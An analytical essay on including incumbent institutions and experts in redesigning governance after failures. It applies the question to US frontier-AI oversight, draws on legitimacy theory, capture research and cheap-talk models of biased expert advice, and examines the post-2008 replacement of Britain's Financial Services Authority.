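# Including existing institutions and experts in the design of AI governance: effects on legitimacy and competence

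## The question, the parties and the terms

When a regulator or an industry fails badly, somebody has to write new rules and often set up new bodies to enforce them. The people who know the subject best tend to be those who worked for that regulator or industry, and many of them share the blame. Excluding them may leave people in charge who do not understand what they govern, but including them may lose the public's trust before the new arrangement starts. In the United States, the choice is still open for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body that would start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Meanwhile, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations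 asked the Senate to have government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

An incumbent is a person, agency, company or expert body that already held a role in the field when the failure happened. A redesign is the making of new rules or institutions afterwards.

### Who the incumbents are in AI

The signatories of the letter to the Senate, dated 16 September 2026, place most of the blame on developers. They accuse the companies of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. They make no separate charge against the companies' safety staff, who test models and write the internal safety rules, and they cite whistleblowers' accounts to support their case. Safety staff are still open to criticism, because the signatories also complain that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies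 keep their own safety commitments.

One complaint about outside evaluators, who test models for developers or check their safety work, is that they depend on those developers. According to the letter, voluntary arrangements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies pledged in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Under this arrangement, each company chooses its own auditors.

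Critics fault existing authorities for acting without rules and for knowing too little. In a policy blueprint of August 2026, ARI complained that the Trump administration was regularly holding up model releases on criteria it had not specified. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites earlier legal scholarship arguing that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and so turn to industry experts for guidance.

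The doubts about standards bodies and academics come largely from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role in AI for self-regulatory organisations (private industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their members) but rejects them as a replacement for public oversight. The economist Luigi Zingales asked whether special interests had captured academic economists, whose supposedly neutral advice regulators rely on. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a book on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter say his question applies to any profession that supplies regulators with information and appointees.

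### Legitimacy and competence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the justificatory sense, an institution is legitimate if its power meets some standard of justification, whatever people think of it. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, it is legitimate if the people under it believe in its right to rule. A regulator can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, as when the public trusts it without good reason or stops trusting a sound regulator over a scandal it did not cause. The political theorist David Beetham tried to combine the two senses by asking whether people's own beliefs would justify the institution, which is a stricter test than whether they approve of it. Polls, votes and rates of compliance measure legitimacy only in the descriptive sense.

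Political scientists also sort legitimacy by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which an institution earns through who takes part and whom they represent, from output legitimacy, which it earns by solving problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the two. It depends on whether decision-makers are accountable, whether outsiders can see how they reached their decisions, and whether the process is efficient and open to organised groups. Schmidt admits that these categories overlap. An interest group supplies input when it speaks for its members, takes part in throughput when it sits in the drafting meetings, and could be said to produce output if its text becomes the rule.

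The terms were developed for the European Union but fit the AI dispute reasonably well. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions in backroom meetings, without political accountability. This objection concerns input and throughput legitimacy, so it would stand even if the resulting rules were excellent. Gains in one kind of legitimacy do not simply make up for losses in another. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, holds that a good process is indispensable but cannot replace representation or results.

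Competence is an institution's ability to understand what it governs and to carry out its task. An agency can have the understanding without the ability to act on it, for instance when its engineers know what is wrong but have no power to order a repair. Competence also differs from output legitimacy, which is the acceptance that good results bring, because a competent body can work well for years without anybody noticing.

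### When to speak of capture

After a failure, the most common charge against a regulator is capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the industry under regulation, where the industry means this to happen and acts to bring it about. They ask three things of anyone who makes the charge:

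- a stated account of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An industry's gains from a rule are not enough to show capture, since the industry may have been lucky or the rule may have served everybody. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. They point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer predicted it. They concede that their standard of proof will miss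 some real cases, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. A legislature in a crisis can seldom wait for such strong proof. It may reasonably exclude a suspect agency's leaders as a precaution, as long as nobody treats the exclusion as a finding that the agency was captured.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when *B − K − C* is at least *η* and strong when it is less, where *B* is the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of 0, an industry could divert 5 and the public would still be better off with the captured rule than with none. Strong capture is a reason to abolish the rule or start again with a new agency, while weak capture calls for repairs that preserve whatever has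 so far kept the industry's influence in check. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, though their evidence is mostly American.

### Four ways of taking part

An incumbent can take part in a redesign by giving evidence, drafting proposals, making decisions, or staffing the new institution. Suppose a ferry capsizes a month after the harbour inspectorate passed it as safe. The chief inspector tells an inquiry why the inspectors skipped the hull checks, and then retires. Two engineers from the ferry companies draft new stability rules. A judge, a foreign naval architect and a passengers' representative strike out a third of the draft and adopt the rest. The new inspectorate hires most of the old inspectors and puts them under a director from another field. The incumbents gave evidence, drafted rules and staffed the new inspectorate, but they made none of the decisions, so neither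 "included" nor "excluded" describes their role well.

### Reasons to include and to exclude

Much of what incumbents know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing the work and never wrote it down. A newcomer can read a company's safety manual and still not know which checks the staff skip when they are in a hurry. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argues for a bipartisan commission with public and private members. Baird describes the engineers, researchers and executives who build AI as the people who understand it best, and notes that they are also sounding the loudest alarms. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators need specialised information from business. These regulators' decisions may look friendly to industry even when they pursue the public interest, and in some cases the public still does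 better than under a ban or no regulation.

Incumbent firms can also obstruct a new body, because they hold the records and staff it needs and can litigate or stall. They have less reason to fight rules they helped to write, and work can move quickly when they consent. In October 2026 Baird found Congress and the president far from consensus on government's role in AI. By early December the six companies had accepted dates for auditors, control standards and board reviews, though the speed of their agreement doesn't show that the terms are good.

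Industry capture may also be wrongly blamed for a regulator's decisions. Historians of regulation long treated the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927 as a classic case of capture by established broadcasters. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this in the record, which showed that every major interest group, including listeners, had backed the decision. Christopher Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling regulator, did find industry influence, but it also found that voters and legislators had pushed the agency towards the industry and given it potentially incompatible aims. Replacing an agency's staff does not correct faults in its statute.

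On the other side, people who ran a failed system have careers and reputations that depend on how the failure is explained. They will tend to prefer an account in which the rules were sound and the circumstances highly unusual, and many will believe it. Honest incumbents can also share a blind spot. The legal scholar James Kwak describes one form of this, cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they think they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. Declarations of financial interests would not reveal this problem. Moss and Carpenter list some remedies from their contributors, including a more diverse set of independent experts and official "devil's advocates" inside agencies.

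Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they are organised and the public, which bears the costs, is not. Dickinson therefore concludes that legislatures should write few technology-specific rules and leave most of the work to general law such as contract and tort. Carpenter and Moss resist that kind of inference, because a company's influence over a rule does not show that the public would be better off without the rule.

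The evidence of lost trust is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. The September signatories declare that AI companies cannot be trusted to set the rules that protect public safety, but they are advocates. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Those figures show a demand for rules, but not how people would feel about a rule that company engineers drafted and a public body adopted.

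The reasons for and against including incumbents apply most strongly to different roles. Incumbents can share most of what they know as witnesses, drafters and staff. Their conflicts of interest do the most direct damage when they have a vote, although drafters can also do considerable damage through how they define terms.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

According to an old argument, if the incumbents know best, they should rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) sets out its three premises: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and if both of these are true, the elite should rule. The conclusion is that the elite should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two premises. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither denial conclusive and argues against the third.

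In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than the patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government in that way, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund argues that a justification of political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Some views do not qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but a view can qualify without being true. Since reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, "they know best" is not an adequate justification even when it is true. Estlund had already used the argument against giving economists extra votes, in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online journal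 Cato Unbound (2006).

Experts can still hold office. In *On Bosses* (2006), a later post in the Cato Unbound debate, Estlund accepts that there can be legitimate bosses and that "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. If an elected legislature delegates a decision to a board of engineers, their authority comes from the delegation. Knowledge still matters in Estlund's account. *Democratic Authority* takes the jury trial as its model. A jury's verdict binds, within limits, even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, testimony and cross-examination make trials fairly good at finding the truth.

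The usual reply to those who fear that Estlund's argument would leave government to the ignorant is that experts may advise without ruling. Expertise is a good reason to ask someone for evidence or a draft, but it is not by itself a reason to let them decide. In practice, this reply is weak when the people who decide cannot judge the advice, because the adviser then effectively rules. An adviser with a stake in the outcome may also slant the advice, a problem that economists have modelled mathematically.

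### Physicists, biologists and the lie detector

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser examine the role experts played in governing three earlier technologies: nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, and forensic tools such as the polygraph. They find that scientists and engineers had a say in all three cases but never sole control. They conclude that self-policing is not enough, that oversight must extend beyond researchers, and that reviews must recur. None of the cases involves experts returning after a disgrace, so they are more relevant to how roles are divided than to how blame is handled.

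In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the gap in the *Physical Review* and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. After the war, American scientists lobbied for civilian control with some success. But officials built a system of secrecy that classified whole fields of knowledge by default, then used it against the scientists who criticised it. Aidinoff and Kaiser treat this as a warning about government overreach. It also shows that shutting experts out of decisions does harm.

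Aidinoff and Kaiser's best case is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms. Biologists voluntarily halted some experiments, and in February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar in California, attended almost entirely by life scientists, proposed safety rules. Those rules became the core of federal guidelines in June 1976. On the evening the guidelines were announced, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the same research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn. University scientists explained their plans to the board, which asked for laboratory inspections and a biohazards committee that went beyond the federal requirements. In February 1977 the city council voted the rules into law. Scientists had drafted the national rules, but in Cambridge they gave evidence and elected councillors decided.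 Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the public process with building the necessary trust, which is plausible, but a city with Harvard and MIT might have prospered under many different rules.

Experts' advice about the polygraph was sound, but it reached only some of the people who needed it. After a judge refused to admit a test result in a 1922 murder trial, a federal court required scientific evidence to rest on methods generally accepted by the scientific community. The polygraph failed that standard, and scientists repeatedly helped to keep it out of court. The rule did not apply to employers. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found limited scientific evidence that the tests worked, and estimated that more than a million a year were used in hiring outside the federal government.

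## When a biased expert's advice is worth having

Advice is harder to use when the adviser wants a particular answer. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can still learn from such an adviser. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) applied a simple version of their model to financial advisers who earn commission. The same version fits an incumbent who advises on a redesign.

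Suppose a legislature must decide how lenient a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most lenient). The best setting for the public, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. An industry expert knows *x*, but the legislature does not. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between the rule it adopts and *x*, so a miss of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.04, four times the loss from a miss of 0.1. The expert's loss is the squared distance between the rule and *x* + *b*, so an expert with a bias *b* of 0.1 always wants a rule 0.1 more lenient than the best one for the public. The legislature knows *b*. The expert can say anything without penalty but cannot prove any of it, and the legislature then adopts whatever rule it thinks best.

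### Why the expert can only give rough answers

If the legislature believed every number it heard, an expert who knew that *x* was 0.5 would say 0.6 and get the rule he wanted. The legislature knows about the bias, so it would subtract 0.1 from whatever he said. The expert would then say 0.7, the legislature would have to subtract 0.2, and so on. Precise reports are never credible, because the expert can always gain by raising the number a little.

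A biased expert can credibly give a rough answer. Suppose the expert can say only "strict" or "lenient", and the legislature responds to each word with the midpoint of the range it stands for. With *b* = 0.1, the dividing line falls at 0.3, so "strict" produces a rule of 0.15 and "lenient" a rule of 0.65. An expert who knows that *x* is exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, and has no reason to prefer either word because both rules are 0.25 away. If *x* is lower, he does better by saying "strict", and if it is higher, he does better by saying "lenient". He would like to raise the rule by 0.1, but saying "lenient" when *x* is below 0.3 would raise it by 0.5, which is too far.

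Codes with more messages work the same way. At each dividing line, the expert's ideal must lie halfway between the rules on either side, which requires each range to be 4*b* longer than the one before it. If the shortest range has length *ℓ*, then *N* ranges fill the scale when *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *ℓ* must be positive, *N* can be no larger than the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For *b* = 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 with two ranges and 1.2 with three, so the expert can use at most two messages. The ranges grow in the direction of the bias, so an industry expert's call for a strict rule is more informative than a call for a lenient one.

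Within a range of length *L*, the average squared miss is *L*²/12, and *x* falls in that range with probability *L*. The legislature's expected loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, which is 0.031 for ranges of 0.3 and 0.7. For *N* ranges, the expected loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss if the ranges were equal, and the second is the additional loss because they are unequal.

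These figures assume that the two sides use the most informative code available. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, points out that an uninformative outcome is also always possible. If the legislature expects only lobbying and ignores the expert, the expert has no reason to say anything useful. This could easily happen after a scandal, even if the expert's bias is small.

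### Ignoring, asking and delegating

A legislature that ignores the expert should choose 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. Asking an expert with *b* = 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.031. Letting him decide cuts it to 0.010, because he always picks a rule exactly 0.1 too lenient. With *b* = 0.3, even two messages are too many (the expression equals 1.2), so the legislature should not believe anything the expert tells it. Asking him then leaves the expected loss at 0.083, and letting him decide raises it to 0.090.

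Ottaviani shows that in this version of the model delegation beats advice whenever advice can convey any information, which requires *b* to be below 0.25. Between 0.25 and about 0.289, the expert cannot give useful advice but would still choose better than the legislature would alone. Delegation uses everything the expert knows but shifts every decision by the same amount, whereas he must leave out much of what he knows for his advice to be credible. The gap is proportionally widest for experts who are nearly impartial. At *b* = 0.01, the expert can send seven distinct messages, but the legislature's loss is still 0.0033 if it asks for his advice, compared with 0.0001 if it lets him decide.

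The legislature can also let the expert decide but forbid any rule more lenient than a fixed limit, an arrangement that Ottaviani takes from the economist Bengt Holmström. The best limit is 1 − *b*, which gives an expected loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3 for *b* up to 0.5. Another option is to have a neutral mediator hear the expert and recommend a rule. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates a result by Goltsman and colleagues that the best possible mediator reduces the expected loss to *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for *b* up to 0.5.

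| Arrangement | Expected loss, *b* = 0.1 | Expected loss, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the expert | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask the expert | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Ask through the best mediator | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Let the expert decide | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Let the expert decide, within a limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

The limit makes little difference when the expert is mildly biased but a large difference when the bias is strong. At *b* = 0.3, it turns delegation from the worst choice into the best. But the legislature can only set the limit correctly if it knows how biased the expert is.

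Paying the expert to be candid does badly by comparison. Ottaviani works out a payment that rises with the strictness of the rule the expert says is needed, and that is just large enough to make him report *x* exactly. If the expert can never be made to pay the legislature, the payment averages *b*. For an expert with a bias of 0.1, that is 0.100 in the same units as the other losses, which is more than the loss from ignoring him.

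*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the case for delegation extends beyond this example. A decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Ottaviani, describing an earlier draft, adds that the proof assumes losses are symmetric and also convex, which means that each further step away from the ideal hurts at least as much as the last.

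The condition about uncertainty matters for a redesign because the case for letting incumbents decide weakens as a public body learns more for itself. Suppose an inquiry has narrowed *x* down to a band 0.3 wide. Choosing the middle of the band then gives an average loss of 0.0075, so the legislature would do slightly better to decide alone than to delegate the decision to an expert with *b* = 0.1.

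Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the expert's decisions usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Once the expert has picked *x* + 0.1, the legislature can work out *x* and will want to overrule him. An expert who expects this will disguise what he knows, which brings back the problem of rough messages. A limit the legislature fixes in advance avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the expert reveals.

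These results count against the usual compromise of letting experts advise but never decide. For an expert with a bias of 0.1, the compromise makes the rules worse by 0.021. There may be good reasons to accept that loss, but they lie outside the model.

### Two experts

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, found that consulting a second informed expert after the first never helps a decision-maker if both experts lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, a single round of advice does not bring out the whole truth, though a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may. If one expert exaggerates in favour of a lenient rule, a colleague who wants a strict rule has a strong reason to correct the exaggeration, while one who also wants leniency has little.

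A second company engineer with the same bias therefore adds seniority and perhaps reassurance to a panel, but no information. The seat should go to someone with the opposite bias, such as an engineer who works for the insurers that pay for accidents. The panel should also let its members answer each other instead of collecting separate statements.

The result depends on both experts knowing the facts. A consumer group may have the right bias but, without access to company records, be unable to tell when the industry's expert is exaggerating. Access to the records may therefore matter as much as having a seat. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) treats the choice of advisers more broadly, as a balance between political alignment, competence and diversity of perspective.

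### Failure from bias and failure from ignorance

In the model so far, the expert knows *x* exactly. After a real failure, people dispute whether the experts saw the danger and preferred to run the risk, or did not see it. In the model, *b* is the preference for risk and *s* is ignorance, measured as the average squared error that remains when the expert makes the best use of what he knows. The average loss from letting him decide is *b*² + *s*. At *b* = 0.1, this is better than ignoring him only if *s* is below 0.073.

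This condition is easy to meet. In Ottaviani's version of an imperfect expert, the expert's information is right with probability *t* and otherwise noise, and he cannot tell which. Then *s* equals (1 − *t*²)/12, so an expert with *b* = 0.1 is still worth putting in charge if his information is right a little over a third of the time. But the calculation assumes that he knows how unreliable his information is and therefore stays close to the middle of the scale. An expert who always treats his information as certain has to be right about 56% of the time to be worth putting in charge. Experts who were confident before a disaster may well have treated their information this way.

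Bias and ignorance can cause equal losses but need different remedies. An expert who knows everything but has a bias of 0.2 causes a loss of 0.04 when in charge, and so does an impartial expert whose incomplete knowledge leaves an error of 0.04. If the legislature demotes both to advisers, the loss from the biased expert rises to 0.061 because he now gives only imprecise advice, while the loss from the ignorant one stays the same because he has no reason to distort his. A limit on leniency reduces the loss from the biased expert to 0.029 but does nothing for the ignorant one. Better data and new colleagues help the ignorant expert but not the biased one, who already knows everything. Krishna and Morgan's warning about experts who are biased in the same direction does not apply to ignorance, since two honest experts who make independent errors are more accurate together than alone.

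A single disaster seldom shows whether an agency was biased or ignorant. In the model, a biased expert always errs in the same direction and an ignorant one errs in both, so a long record of decisions would tell them apart. But real records mostly show errors in one direction, because rules that are too lenient end in accidents and inquiries, while rules that are too strict do harm that few people notice. An agency that errs at random will therefore look biased to anyone who studies only its disasters. Regulators who sincerely share the industry's outlook, as in Kwak's account of cultural capture, still count as biased here, because they would choose *x* + *b* and would slant their advice to get it.

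Replacing a poorly informed expert with a better-informed one may not improve the advice as much as a legislature hopes. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes tensions, across a wide range of circumstances, between an adviser's competence and the quality of advice a leader can expect.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that the legislature knows the expert's bias, but people argue about exactly that after a failure. Uncertainty about the size of the bias makes delegation more dangerous, because the loss grows faster than the bias. Putting an expert with a known bias of 0.25 in charge produces a loss of 0.0625, which is less than the loss from ignoring him. If he is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.5, the average bias is the same but the expected loss is 0.125. Advice improves, however, if the legislature doesn't know which way the expert leans and both directions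 are equally likely. The legislature then has no reason to adjust his report up or down, so it can take moderate reports at face value. Ottaviani shows that asking for advice in this case does as well as delegating within the best limits. Industry experts rarely fit this case, because everyone can guess which way they lean.

More often, the decision-maker doesn't know whether an expert is honest or an advocate posing as honest. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, models a decision-maker who pays to consult such experts one at a time. Biased experts imitate honest ones to discourage further consultation. As a result, the decision-maker can be worse off with more experts to ask, or with more trustworthy ones. The advice to enlarge the panel is therefore safest when the members' interests are known.

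Some listeners also fail to allow for bias. If the expert is sure that his audience will follow him blindly, asking him amounts to delegating the decision to him, which does little harm when his bias is small. A mixed audience does worse. In Ottaviani's model, if half the listeners are credulous and half are shrewd, an expert with *b* = 0.1 overstates *x* by 0.2. The shrewd listeners subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth, while the credulous ones lose 0.04. Ottaviani suspects that some of these effects would change if the decision had to stay within the scale.

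The model also covers only one decision, while a new regulator makes thousands. Experts who hope to be consulted again have a reason to give good advice, although Ottaviani cites research in which concern for reputation distorts advice. A legislature that expects to need the expert next year has a reason to keep its promise not to overrule him this year. It can also compare past advice with results, which gradually shows how biased the expert is and reduces the legislature's own uncertainty. An arrangement that gives incumbents wide discretion at the start and less after a few years would fit this pattern, provided someone keeps the records and the incumbents cannot block the change.

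Finally, the model leaves out public trust. Even when a legislature has properly delegated a decision, people may reject the rule because of who chose it. If the support and compliance lost by letting an incumbent decide are worth more than 0.021, a legislature facing a bias of 0.1 should ask for advice and make the decision itself. Asking leaves it 0.053 better off than ignoring the expert, so excluding him would be better only if hearing him did more than 0.053 of damage to trust, about two and a half times the threshold for letting him decide. The model can't be used to estimate this damage, which probably differs between a dull technical standard and a rule that follows a fatal disaster.

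## Bank regulators after 2008: agencies abolished, staff kept

After the 2008 banking crisis, Britain and the United States each abolished a bank regulator and kept most of its staff. In Britain, existing officials also explained what had gone wrong and drafted much of the new approach, while ministers and Parliament chose the new structure.

### Two failures and two explanations

Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated all of British finance. It handled both prudential regulation, which aims to keep firms sound, and conduct regulation, which protects customers from unfair treatment. In September 2007 depositors began a run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock. In October 2008 the government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), eventually putting in £45.5 billion.

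The FSA's internal auditors examined Northern Rock first. *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (4NI, 2008) reports their findings that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about how changing markets threatened its business model, and that nobody senior had properly checked the supervisors' work. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) quotes the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitting that the work had fallen below an acceptable standard. But the FSA's board stood by its "principles-based" philosophy, which left banks' boards with the main responsibility for their soundness. The board added, in a statement republished by Mondo Visione, that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The auditors also described Northern Rock as an extreme case. The finance professor Jayanth Varma objected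 on his blog that, if so, a general overhaul of supervision made no sense.

Incumbents could be expected to prefer this explanation, that the approach was sound but one team had applied it badly. Three years later, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) reached almost the opposite conclusion about RBS. In *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), its review team found that, with one exception, the bank's supervisors had largely done what their superiors expected of them. They had held 119 scheduled meetings with RBS in under four years, compared with eight at Northern Rock over a somewhat shorter period.

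The review team blamed the approach itself. Senior managers had given low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due. Supervisors relied on assurances from bank boards, and banks that cooperated earned a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision. The number of people supervising RBS fell from seven at the start of 2005 to four and a half by October 2007, as the bank completed its disastrous takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. It had risen to 23 by June 2011. Only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks.

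Ministers had encouraged this. In 2005, after Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business, the FSA's chairman wrote to reassure him that only six of its staff supervised HSBC. The board saw the letter and did not object. Carrigan found the same at the Minerals Management Service, where elected politicians had pushed the regulator towards the industry.

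Replacing the supervisors might have helped if they had ignored a good approach, but if they had followed a bad one, the people to replace were its designers.

### An agency investigates itself

In October 2008 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked Adair Turner to explain the crisis and recommend reforms. Turner had become chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) only the month before, so he had not made the decisions for which the agency was being criticized. In *The Turner Review* (FSA, 2009), he rejected much of the agency's old philosophy, including the beliefs that markets generally correct themselves and that banks' managers could be relied on to balance risk and return.

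Turner was more protective of the agency elsewhere. He called the description "light touch" "somewhat of a caricature". He also found no clear link between how a country organised its regulators and how well it had come through the crisis. Spain's central bank supervised its banks and Canada had a separate regulator, yet both countries had done relatively well up to then. This finding suited an agency that might be broken up, and the Spanish example became weaker when Spain's banks needed European rescue money in 2012. But Turner acknowledged that an agency with both jobs might let conduct work crowd out prudential work in good times. The FSA's later count of its board's topics suggests that this had happened.

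The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers to the regulator, welcomed Turner's "frank exposition of what went wrong" in its response, *The Turner Review* (2009). In the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis*, members of Parliament wrote that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks but had already begun to correct its mistakes. Neither document measures public opinion.

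The FSA published its account of RBS only under pressure. In December 2010 it announced, giving very brief reasons, that it had found no grounds for further enforcement action over the bank's failure. After a public outcry and a letter from the Treasury Committee's chairman, it agreed to explain both that decision and its own supervision of the bank. The director of internal audit led the review of supervision. The enforcement team that had carried out the original investigation explained why there would be no charges. Two outside advisers with full access to the FSA's files checked whether the full account was fair and balanced.

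Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* is unfair in its claim that the FSA cleared itself, because the review team had called the agency's approach flawed and its staffing far too low. The claim is more justified for the enforcement decision, which the FSA's own lawyers had made and then defended, so the enforcement team was judging its own work. Turner, by contrast, could criticise his predecessors' philosophy with little risk to himself.

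### The split of 2013

The government that took office in 2010 decided to break up the FSA, partly because it thought a wide remit had distracted the agency from financial stability. Two regulators took over on 1 April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a subsidiary of the Bank of England, became responsible for the soundness of about 1,700 banks, insurers and large investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began supervising the conduct of about 26,000 firms and the soundness of most of the smaller ones.

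Few people lost their jobs in the reorganization. The Financial Services Authority's *FSA Annual Report 2012/13* (2013) records that about 1,200 employees moved to the PRA and the Bank of England. Everyone else stayed where they were, because the FCA was legally the same company as the FSA under a new name. According to Cover's *New regulator to boast 4,000 staff*, the FSA said employment law required staff to transfer with their work.

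The leadership changed more than the staff. The FSA's pre-crisis leaders had gone, but their successors still came from finance and its regulators. The government had first chosen Sants to run the PRA, but he left in 2012 and the post went to Andrew Bailey, a Bank of England official. The Bank had sent Bailey to the FSA as deputy head of its prudential unit to prepare for the change (Bank of England, 2011), and he was running that unit by the time of his appointment (Burroughes, 2013). The PRA's first three independent directors were a former building society chief executive, a former building society regulator and a partner in a City law firm (HSF Kramer, 2013). Martin Wheatley, the FCA's first chief executive, had run Hong Kong's securities regulator before joining the FSA in 2011. The FCA's chairman, John Griffith-Jones, had led the British arm of KPMG, which audited HBOS, another bank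 that failed in 2008.

The Bank of England (2013) explained that its staff and the FSA's prudential unit had developed the PRA's approach together over about two years. Supervisors were to rely more on their own judgement, look further ahead and concentrate on the firms that could do the most damage. Parliament also added a safeguard that the FSA had lacked. If the PRA appears to have failed as a regulator, it must investigate and report to the Treasury, and the findings must normally be made public.

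### Cost, turnover and skills

The National Audit Office's *Regulating financial services* (2014) put the two regulators' combined running costs for their first year at £664 million, £127 million (24%) more than the FSA's in its last year. About £34 million of the increase paid for changes in approach, mainly more front-line staff. About £37 million paid for having two organisations instead of one, and another £36 million was due to both. The transition cost a further £117 million.

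How much staff turnover rose depends largely on which year is the baseline. Figures that Reuters obtained from the regulators showed people resigning at annual rates of 12% from the FCA and 11% from the PRA, compared with 6.9% in the FSA's final year (WealthBriefing, 2013). Carrier Management (2013) carried the warning of a "regulatory brain drain". The National Audit Office calculated rates of 9.7% for the FCA and 11.7% for the PRA, compared with 7.4% to 10.9% at the FSA over the previous three years, and saw no significant short-term increase. The PRA's rate was high by either measure.

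High performers made up 31% of resignations from the FCA and 26% from the PRA, whose parent, the Bank of England, aimed for less than 20%. Most people who left the PRA went to banks, insurers and professional firms, and 81% of those who completed an exit survey had secured higher basic pay. In September 2013, 76% of PRA supervisors had spent less than two years with the firms they supervised, so the PRA had kept the FSA's workforce but little of its knowledge of particular banks.

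Supervisors at both regulators told the auditors that the split had given prudential and conduct work a clearer focus and encouraged earlier intervention. Firms praised the PRA's specialists, though a minority thought supervisors at both bodies lacked practical experience of the markets. Coordination was generally good because staff knew each other from the FSA, but some worried that this would fade. The auditors thought it was too early to judge value for money. Staffing remained a problem for the FCA, and it listed staffing as a risk years later, according to Rowe in *FCA and staff resourcing*.

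### The defence of continuity

The strongest reason for keeping the staff was that supervision had to continue during the crisis, and an agency could hardly have done that work while dismissing its staff. In 2008 FSA supervisors were collecting more detailed data on banks' funding, pressing RBS to raise £12 billion from its shareholders and watching several other weak banks. They then analysed banks' balance sheets for the government's rescue schemes.

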